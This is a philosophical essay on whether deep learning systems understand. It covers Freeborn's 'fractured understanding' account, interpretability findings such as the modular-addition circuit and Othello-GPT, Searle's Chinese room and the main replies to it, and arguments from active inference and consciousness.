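Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree and ties it to particular properties of a system. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict Mars a short way ahead from his own observations, and so understood its motion a little. Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton understood more again because he could derive the ellipse from a force. On Freeborn's account, an agent understands a property of its target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

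- Part of the agent works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property through real regularities and not by memorising examples.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the parts of the model to the target.
- The agent can use the model to derive the property reliably, at least approximately.

For the second condition, Freeborn builds on Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A hypothesis H captures a pattern in data D only if

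L(H) + L(D given H) < L(D)

where L is the length of the shortest description in bits. For example, adding two numbers modulo 113 means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. A table of the answers to all 12,769 possible sums takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule fits in one line of code. Compression isn't enough by itself, because an image classifier can also compress its training data by relying on backgrounds that happen to go with the right labels. Freeborn therefore adds a test of robustness, in which the answers should stay the same when someone changes things that don't matter, such as the background.

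The bridge principles for an orbit network include the steps that turn positions into symbols and back. They count as part of the agent only if they are fixed in advance and run automatically. A probe that a researcher trains later can provide evidence about the agent, but it adds nothing to what the agent understands. Freeborn doesn't try to explain aboutness, and assumes that some naturalistic theory, such as teleosemantics, can do so. This account of understanding therefore depends on an answer to the question about content.

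Freeborn applies the conditions to four networks. The first learned the value of a function at 262,144 points in space. The function is zero exactly on the surface of a ring. The surface where the network's output is zero also has one hole, although the training data contained no explicit information about holes. Freeborn concludes that the system understands this feature of the ring. But the network does not output the number of holes, and a separate program has to extract the surface and count them. Freeborn describes the extraction step as part of the agent in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. The fourth condition clearly holds only if the extraction step is part of the agent.

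The second example uses Brahe's observations of Mars. One version of the network fits curves to the recorded angles and captures some real patterns, such as the planet's apparent backward loops, but it doesn't derive them from an orbit. The other version fits the parameters of an ellipse. It estimates an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and about 687 days. But Freeborn built the ellipse into this version, and admits that it is debatable how much of the understanding belongs to the network.

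A third network learned from 60% of the sums modulo 113. It soon got those right, but only much later began to answer the other 40% correctly. The fourth network is Othello-GPT. Freeborn counts its internal representation of the board as understanding of the state of the game.

### Real but fractured

By these conditions, the first orbit network plausibly understands something about planets' paths, because it predicts where planets will be in solar systems it has never seen. It does not meet the conditions for understanding the force. Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep learning often produces understanding like this, which is real but patchy and hard to extend.

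Freeborn expects the fractures to take several forms. A network's internal variables may not match the natural variables of its subject, and it may combine factors that would be more useful apart. It may use many local rules where a few principles would do, so that a small, irrelevant change to the input can trigger a different rule. It may also rely on cues that hold only in its training data.

The philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part lends no support to the others. An observation of Mars that fits Newton's law also supports what the law implies about Jupiter. In a table of separate predictions, a correct entry for Mars is no evidence for the entry for Jupiter. Freeborn thinks many networks lie between these extremes.

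Freeborn makes the hypothesis more testable by specifying what produces unity. If the hypothesis were only that understanding is often fractured and sometimes isn't, it would be hard to refute. The network for sums found a general rule because sums follow a simple one, the network could represent it, and the training penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions. Without that penalty, it would have kept memorising. In Liu's short-window network, the restriction on input seems to play a similar role to the penalty.

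### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding in language models into three tiers and cite evidence for each from studies of the models' internal workings. The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different appearances of the same thing. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, means connecting concepts into facts. In a transformer, layers called multilayer perceptrons make many of these connections. In a simplified example, such a layer first combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one feature. A threshold then blocks the feature if it is too weak, and learned weights add associated information, such as "in San Francisco", for later layers to use. Interventions on real models support the view that models retrieve facts mainly in these layers. For facts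 that change, Beckmann and Queloz give the example of Othello-GPT, which updates its internal representation of the board as the game goes on.

At the highest tier, principled understanding, a model replaces many separate facts with a procedure that generates them. The induction head, a circuit that completes repeated patterns, is a step in this direction. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text and "Michael" appears again, one part of the circuit has already marked "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael", and another part finds the mark and copies the word. The circuit works equally well for random symbols, so it is a general method rather than a memory of one name, though it doesn't yet explain any facts.

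Their best example is again addition modulo 113. Neel Nanda and other researchers found that a small transformer had learned to treat the numbers as angles on a circle, where each unit is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. To add 55 and 71, the network combines angles of 175.2 and 226.2 degrees to get 401.4. Subtracting a full turn leaves 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13, which is the correct remainder. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and this one. On this circle, 13 scores 1 and 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to separate reliably. The network therefore repeats the calculation on other circles, where each unit is a larger angle. If the angle were 40 times as large, 14 would score −0.61 and 13 would still score 1, so adding up the scores from all the circles puts 13 well ahead.

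The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different stages of training to compare the circuit with the memorised answers. The circuit formed gradually while the network was still getting new sums wrong. Its answers to these sums improved sharply only after the penalty on large weights had removed what it had memorised. This is better evidence of a principle than correct answers alone, because it identifies the procedure and shows that the network depends on it.

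Calling this the highest kind of understanding still seems generous. The network can't apply its method to any modulus except 113, or relate its sums to clocks or days of the week. A child who can do both understands modular addition better, even if the child makes more mistakes. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a language model runs several mechanisms in parallel. As Freeborn reports their view, only some of these resemble understanding. They don't claim that models understand as people do.

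### Checking a proof and understanding it

A system might even have the right rules and states and still miss something, as the domino computer was meant to show. Gupta and Pruthi make a similar argument about mathematical proofs. Euclid proved that no finite list can contain all the prime numbers. To show this, we multiply the primes on the list together and add 1. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, the result is 31. Dividing 31 by any of the three leaves a remainder of 1, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list.

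A system that treats a proof as a sequence of states can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. Gupta and Pruthi reply that this is only verification. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people also want to know why the steps are "linked together in one order rather than in another". Don Zagier gave a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. Many mathematicians can check this proof easily but struggle to understand it. Someone who understands a proof can pick out its key step, explain why that step was a natural one to try, and outline the overall strategy.

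This is a good argument against equating understanding with knowing which state comes next, but it is weaker against models that also record what depends on what. Someone who understands Euclid's proof can say whether subtracting 1 would work as well as adding it. It would, since 2 × 3 × 5 − 1 is 29, which isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 either. A system could answer this by modelling how the conclusion depends on the remainder, and Dellsén's account treats models of dependence as the core of understanding. Gupta and Pruthi's complaint that richer models would fit anything doesn't apply here, because a model of dependence can fail by giving wrong answers to new questions like this one. They reject the idea that having a world model is enough for understanding, but they don't deny that AI can understand.

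### What failure proves

The history of astronomy supports Vafa and colleagues on the point that a model can make useful predictions while being mistaken about what produces the observations. The model that Kepler replaced lasted for nearly 1,500 years, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025). It gave astronomers useful predictions using epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles, although planets don't move that way.

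The same history makes it harder to argue that the network understands nothing because it lacks a force law. Kepler surely understood something about orbits without Newton's law. But the network's failure goes further than Kepler's ignorance. Kepler could have looked for a pattern in a list of distances and forces. The network was given examples of the forces and still didn't relate them to distance, even though it could predict the positions needed to calculate distance.

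People also rely on fragmentary knowledge. A physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and the same skill would probably fail on the moon. Chess grandmasters recognise patterns that they can't fully put into words. If fragmentary knowledge never counted as understanding, people would understand much less than we normally think. But the physicist can also work out on paper how a ball would fall on the moon, and the orbit network has shown no sign of any similar ability.

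Results from one network trained only on coordinates also can't settle what much larger systems understand. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five orbits, a model received 450 positions and ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt called the values "outcomes" and never mentioned force. Models like these can state Newton's law when asked, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied. That would be a gap in understanding, but a different one from not knowing the law.

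Newer systems have since replaced all three, and in 2026 the leading ones proved conjectures that had been open for decades. They can't have copied those proofs, because nobody had written them. Finding a long proof involves choosing steps that lead toward the conclusion, which is closer to what Poincaré had in mind than checking each line. These proofs are much stronger evidence of understanding than accurate predictions of familiar orbits. That understanding could still be fractured, since a system can be excellent in one area and unreliable in the next.

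A better version of the orbit test could help to find them. Researchers could give a current system the same data with and without the word "force", to test whether it lacks the law or fails to identify where the law applies. They could also simulate planets under a law that isn't in any textbook, with a pull proportional to 1/r^2.5 instead of 1/r². A system that had only memorised Newton's law would give the wrong forces, while one that could infer the law from the orbits would find the new exponent.

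## Searle's Chinese room: original and borrowed meaning

The American philosopher John Searle held that no program can produce understanding by itself, however well a computer performs when running it. He would have denied that a network understood anything even if it passed a demanding test of understanding, such as inferring an unfamiliar law of gravity from orbits.

### The man in the room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but readers assume that he didn't. Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such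 programs literally understood the stories, a position Searle called "strong AI". He didn't object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and he follows an English rulebook for matching characters by their shapes and passing others back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and he is passing out the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the story either.

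The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets this out in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument, which uses the thought experiment to support its third premise:

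1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither is semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. So programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

"Formal" means each step depends on the shapes of the symbols, not on what they mean. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He also allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might have thoughts. But he believed anything with thoughts must share the brain's causal power to produce them, and that running a program doesn't provide this power.

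A second distinction, between original and derived intentionality, explains why computers seem to understand. A state has original intentionality if it is about something without anyone having to interpret it. Searle thought a person's belief about rain was like this. Printed words have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who write and read them. Searle thought the same was true of computers. He wrote that the intentionality they appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those ...".

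### A rulebook that forecasts rain

Schank's programs relied on fixed scripts, so perhaps the man only needs a better rulebook. Suppose the new rulebook contains a generative model of the weather in the street outside. The man keeps a sheet with two columns, headed 雨 ("rain") and 晴 ("clear sky"), but he doesn't know what either character means. Every hour someone passes in a slip, which shows 伞 ("umbrella") if there is an open umbrella in the street. When a slip shows 伞, he follows these steps.

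| Step | 雨 | 晴 |
|---|---|---|
| Number carried over from the last hour | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Number in the rulebook for 伞 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Product ÷ 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Forecast for the next hour | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The last row allows for changes in the weather. In this model, rain has a 0.7 chance of lasting another hour, and a clear sky has a 0.2 chance of turning to rain. The predicted probability of rain is therefore 0.77 × 0.7 + 0.23 × 0.2, or about 0.59. The man has inverted a generative model and used it to make a prediction, but he does not know that any of this concerns rain. He understands the numerals, but someone could replace them with unfamiliar marks and give him tables for combining them.

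The new rulebook doesn't affect the first two premises of the general argument, since the man still handles symbols by their shapes and human minds still have contents. The third premise also holds if we take "by itself" strictly. The same sheet would work equally well in a factory where 雨 stood for an overheating machine and 伞 for a warning light, so the arithmetic doesn't make the sheet about rain. Wiese's cash register and Newman's objection to pure structure led to much the same conclusion.

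But this room contains more than syntax. The slips depend on real umbrellas, which depend on real rain. If the café next door opens its awning whenever the forecast for 雨 exceeds a half, the number also guides an action whose success depends on the weather. A defender of teleosemantics or structural representation could therefore accept Searle's conclusion about programs and still hold that the number on the sheet is about rain. This position is compatible with Searle's later wording, in a passage that the MIT Open Learning Library reproduces, where he asks about the abstract properties of programs as opposed to the causal properties of physical systems.

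The philosopher David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The parody shows that a physical process can have properties that its written instructions lack. It leaves open whether computers have what understanding requires, and Searle thought they didn't.

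Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and asked why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. The man's sheet produces no rain either, but it does produce a real forecast, and a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums. The comparison with rain therefore supports Searle's argument only if understanding is more like rain than like forecasting or adding, which his opponents deny.

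Better performance alone can't refute Searle's argument, because he already supposed that the man's answers were perfect. This is a problem for Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, which maintains that large language models fatally undermine the argument. Evidence about what happens inside a network is more relevant, because it shows that a rulebook for good answers may need states that track a game board or the weather, rather than just rules that pair one symbol with another. This makes it less obvious that the room lacks understanding, but it doesn't show that any of Searle's premises are false.

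### The man and the system

According to the best-known objection, the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the system as a whole may. The system includes the man, the rulebook, the paper and the stored characters.

Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. In the weather version, he could stand in a downpour calculating a new figure for 雨 without connecting the character with the rain falling on him.

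The computer scientist John McCarthy disputed Searle's inference from the man to the process he carries out. McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) compares the man to Mr Hyde and the process to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the process may, if it meets certain other conditions for understanding. The philosopher David Cole developed a similar reply. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle. A program could even produce one set of memories and opinions in Chinese and another in Korean, with each speaker denying any knowledge of the other's language. Cole concluded that if running the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to a "virtual" mind distinct from the man.

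Searle replied that such a subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He accused his critics of assuming that the system understands because its answers are good, which is the inference his example was meant to put in doubt. He was right that the systems reply doesn't establish any understanding, but it does show that the man's ignorance is weak evidence about the whole system. As the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland observed, no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English.

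Searle also objected that the reply would count his stomach as a mind, since it too takes something in, processes it and puts something out. He saw no principled way to distinguish the stomach from the Chinese-speaking subsystem. The generative model helps distinguish them. If someone secretly changes the 0.77 on the sheet to 0.10, the forecast for rain falls to 0.25 and the awning stays closed. The room has a separate estimate of something outside it, which evidence can correct and which affects what happens next. A stomach may have no such estimate, which experiments could test. Searle could still deny that having an estimate amounts to having a mind, but his opponents would no longer have to treat every organ alike.

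In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that computation itself depends on an observer. He claimed that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them matches the word processor Wordstar. Chalmers and others answered that a real computer would also have entered different states if its inputs had been different. The weather sheet passes this test because a slip without 伞 would have produced different numbers. An observer who matches a wall's movements to a program afterwards has no reason to expect the match to hold for any other input.

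The room's speed also matters. Daniel Dennett argued that a system as slow as the room wouldn't count as intelligent in a changing environment, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that slowness doesn't rule out thought. Maudlin seems right about answering questions on a story, which can be done however long it takes. But if the man takes a week to calculate a forecast, the café can't use it to decide whether to open its awning in an hour. A predictive version of the room would have to be fast enough for the world it predicts, so the picture of a lone clerk shuffling paper is a poor guide to it.

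### Giving the room a body

According to the robot reply, the man doesn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means because nothing connects the word with hamburgers. A computer inside a robot could see, handle and cook hamburgers, so its symbols might have meanings.

Searle thought that anyone who gives this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols, since the reply adds causal connections with the world. But he argued that these connections don't add understanding. He imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to process. The same is true of the weather room if a camera replaces the slips and a motor opens the awning.

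The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection, which doesn't show that every kind is wrong. He admitted that nobody yet knew which kinds were right, and theories of content such as teleosemantics try to specify them. Defenders of these theories would also argue that what the man knows is irrelevant. If the robot destroys a city while the man follows his rules, the man hasn't committed the crime, because the robot's actions aren't his. Similarly, the robot might see a hamburger even though the man inside it sees only paper.

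Searle's critics also combined the replies by imagining a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a computer that simulates every synapse in a human brain. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to say that such a robot had thoughts, but only until we learned that a formal program controlled it. A close view of a brain can raise the same doubt, which weakens his argument. In the early eighteenth century, Gottfried Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and seeing parts push one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Someone walking between enlarged neurons would likewise see chemicals crossing gaps. If this doesn't show that brains lack understanding, seeing the man run the robot's program doesn't show that the robot lacks it.

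### Dennett: borrowed all the way down

Dennett accepted that computers have only derived intentionality and argued that people do too. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, quotes his comparison of two shopping lists. Dennett thought that a list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper, because what the items mean depends on their role in a larger scheme of purposes. For human beings, that scheme goes back to natural selection, which designed us as programmers design computers.

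One of Dennett's examples is a coin detector made to accept US quarters. According to a Rutgers University text, the device would go into the same internal state if someone in Panama inserted a quarter-balboa. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake. Once people in Panama use the detector for their own coins, accepting a US quarter becomes the mistake, even though nothing inside the device has changed. In keeping with his intentional stance, Dennett thought that there is no deeper fact about what human states mean either, beyond the functions that selection and use have given them.

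Nanay objects that Dennett's argument needs natural selection to explain why people have the minds they have, which some philosophers of biology deny it can do. Suppose a mutation gives a useful trait to one of two siblings. She survives and passes it to her daughter, while her brother, who lacks it, dies. According to the philosopher Elliott Sober, mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait. She would have had it even if her uncle had lived, so selection explains only his absence. Karen Neander answers that selection helps to explain traits when its effects accumulate over many generations. Her answer is plausible for complex organs, because selection removes some lineages and spreads others, which affects where the next useful mutation is likely to occur. But Dennett's argument still depends on Neander being right.

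"Derived" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a state's content came from somewhere else, or that the content depends on someone's present interpretation. A child learns language from other people, but her belief that it is raining keeps its meaning even when they misinterpret it. If natural selection gave human thoughts their content, those thoughts are derived only in the first sense, and Searle's distinction needs the second. Dennett's argument therefore doesn't show that human thoughts depend on an interpreter, as words on a page do. But it does undercut the common argument that a machine's states must depend on one because the machine was designed. Having a designer doesn't settle whether a state depends on an interpreter once it exists.

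For Dretske, whether content is original or borrowed depends on its history. He compared a machine's apparent beliefs to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong origin. He thought that learning can supply the right origin, so his theory seems to allow original content in a machine that learns. On this view, the rulebook in the weather room would have a better claim to original content if its numbers had changed in response to failed forecasts than if a meteorologist had written it out.

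### Acting to stay alive

Some supporters of active inference think that learning isn't enough if the system only receives data. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Karl Friston and Andy Clark, compare living organisms with generative AI. Both use generative models, but an organism's model serves to control the interactions that keep the organism alive. It therefore has to capture and control what the organism will sense as a result of its own actions. The organism constantly tests its best model by intervening in the world. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that genuine understanding can't develop without this testing, which the passive models of generative AI lack.

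Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, link survival to prediction. An organism can survive only in a limited range of states. For a fish, being out of water is "surprising" in the technical sense, and a fish that doesn't avoid such surprises soon dies. A warm-blooded animal predicts a body temperature near 37 °C, and its reflexes make the prediction true, much as spinal reflexes carry out a predicted movement.

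If a child expects a pan to be cool and touches it, the burn corrects that expectation. A language model learning only from text can be trained on thousands of warnings about hot pans, but the training corrects only its predictions of the next word. Like the octopus on the telegraph cable, the model cannot check words against the things they refer to.

This argument resembles the robot reply, since the missing ingredient in both is a system's interaction with the world. It is more demanding, because the model must develop through action, so adding a camera and arms to a finished program wouldn't be enough. However, the argument combines three possible requirements, and a system could meet some without meeting the others.

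| System | Learns from the effects of its own actions | Has a physical body | Must act to keep itself going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained only on text | No | No | No |
| Software agent trained on the results of running its own code | Yes | No | No |
| Robot trained by trial and error | Yes | Yes | No |
| A single *E. coli* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pezzulo's group argues convincingly that acting provides valuable evidence. Acting can reveal what depends on what and expose mistakes like those in the Doom agent's simulator. But a learner can also get evidence from others' actions, as Dreamer 4's model did from recordings of other players. Acting doesn't guarantee a good model either, since the simulated bacteria that pursued only their goal learned poor ones.

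A physical body seems to matter mainly for some subjects. When a software agent edits a file, runs the program and reads the error message, it acts on something real and checks a prediction about it. This is a reasonable basis for content about files and programs, but a much weaker one for content about hamburgers, for which a robot in a kitchen would have a better basis. It is hard to see what a body would add to the mathematical proofs that AI systems have found.

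According to *Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, 2024), some generative models mainly predict the outcomes of actions, while others explicitly reconstruct the surroundings, and the two kinds give an organism different forms of understanding. If so, it may be better to ask which form an AI system lacks than whether it has genuine understanding.

An organism's needs affect whose purposes set the standard for its signals, although, as the bacterium example showed, they don't by themselves make those signals true or false. The weather room's forecast succeeds when the café owner's cushions stay dry, so an interpreter's interests still decide what counts as success. A bacterium, however, needs sugar whatever anyone else wants. If a machine had something of its own at stake, that might therefore answer the charge that its meanings are borrowed, even if it added little to how well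 the machine understands.

Many AI agents now act through software tools, and some control robots, so "passive" no longer describes AI in general. It matters whether acting changes the model. If engineers have frozen an agent's weights, a failed test can change its plans for the current task but not the underlying model. If they train the agent on such failures, the model itself develops through action, as Pezzulo's group requires. Such an agent still doesn't have to succeed to exist, although its developers may replace it if it fails. Anyone who thinks understanding is based on testing by intervention should expect these agents to acquire some understanding. Someone who requires self-maintenance can consistently deny that they do, but then has to explain what survival adds to the testing.

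Searle would have rejected the whole approach. He could put the man from the room inside a robot that has to keep its temperature at 37 °C and have him calculate every prediction and error. The man wouldn't know that 37 was a temperature, or that the robot would break down if he made a mistake. Fodor's objection applies again. The man's ignorance doesn't show that the robot's states are about nothing, unless understanding requires something that only a conscious subject can have.

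### Does meaning require consciousness?

In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen says we assume that someone who says "It's raining" knows about weather and has felt rain on their skin. She thinks that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". Her example includes both a causal connection with rain and the experience of feeling it. A robot with a moisture sensor has the causal connection but perhaps not the experience.

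Searle came to think that a state has original intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious, a view he defended in the early 1990s as the connection principle. He argued that thoughts present things in one way rather than another. For example, someone can want water without wanting H₂O, although these are the same substance. Searle thought that facts about behaviour and wiring could never determine which of the two a person wanted, but that consciousness could. An unconscious belief still has content on this view, because the believer could become aware of it.

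The theory of phenomenal intentionality holds that original aboutness comes from the felt character of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Terry Horgan as calling this "the real moral" of the Chinese room. The theory would explain why the man's calculations seem empty. It might also explain why a thought is about rain, when the number on the sheet could equally be about open umbrellas. But it isn't clear that feelings are precise enough for this. Hilary Putnam argued that a brain that had always been in a vat, fed signals by a computer, couldn't use the word "vat" to refer to real vats because it had no contact with any. If its experiences could feel just like ours, then how they feel doesn't determine what its words refer to.

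The Encyclopedia raises further difficulties. We credit toddlers and dogs with some understanding of language without first finding out what their experience is like. A person might hear "What is the sum of 5 and 7?", have the conscious experience of understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?", and correctly answer "12". Most of us would be reluctant to say that the experience determines which question this person understood. And if creatures without consciousness could behave exactly as we do, natural selection couldn't have favoured those who really understood over those who only seemed to.

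Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether in neurons or in silicon. They often defend this by imagining that surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in the same way. The person goes on talking as before. According to the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, Searle's view seems to imply that the person would at some point stop meaning anything by the words. Chalmers finds such a loss implausible, since the person's reasoning and speech would show no sign of it. Searle can accept the strange result because in his view the chips may lack the causal powers of neurons, so the thought experiment makes his position look less plausible but doesn't refute it.

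Some researchers use the free energy principle to explain consciousness by the temporal depth of generative models, meaning roughly how far into the past and future the models reach. In *The intentional structure of generative models*, Davoody Beni (2025) interprets this account in line with intentionalism, a family of views that explain experience by its directedness, or aboutness. Horgan, by contrast, explains aboutness by experience. Davoody Beni also stresses that intentionalism is committed to the contents of mental acts and not to the outside objects they may concern, so a model can be directed at something that doesn't exist.

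If this is right, a critic can't dismiss a generative model's content because nobody has shown that the system is conscious, since content comes first in the explanation. But the old problem of what gives a model its content remains. The forecast on the weather sheet covers the next hour, and extending it wouldn't explain why the numbers are about rain and not a factory.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* proposes that active inference is necessary for a change in what someone consciously perceives. A stimulus that became conscious without any active inference would count against the proposal. This would be hard to test, because active inference includes even the brain's control over how strongly it weights its signals, and removing all such activity might make a person unconscious. Even if the proposal is true, a necessary condition may not be sufficient, so it gives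 no reason to think that every robot that uses active inference is conscious.

Much of what people conclude from the Chinese room depends on the premise that original intentionality requires consciousness. Without this premise, the argument supports the claim that a program doesn't by itself determine what its symbols are about. Defenders of teleosemantics already accept this claim, as do people who explain content by combining structure with use. The man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether a bacterium's signals, Othello-GPT's representation of the board or a connected weather room have contents of their own.

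If the connection principle is true, none of these systems has original intentionality unless it has states that could be conscious. A rat's inner map would be about the maze only if it were suitably connected with the rat's experience, however well it guided the rat to food. Tools, a body and something at stake would help give an AI agent original intentionality only if they helped make it conscious. To conclude that computers have no thoughts, one must also assume that no computer is conscious. Someone who agreed with Chalmers that the right organisation produces consciousness in silicon as well as in neurons could accept the connection principle and still credit a robot with thoughts about rain.
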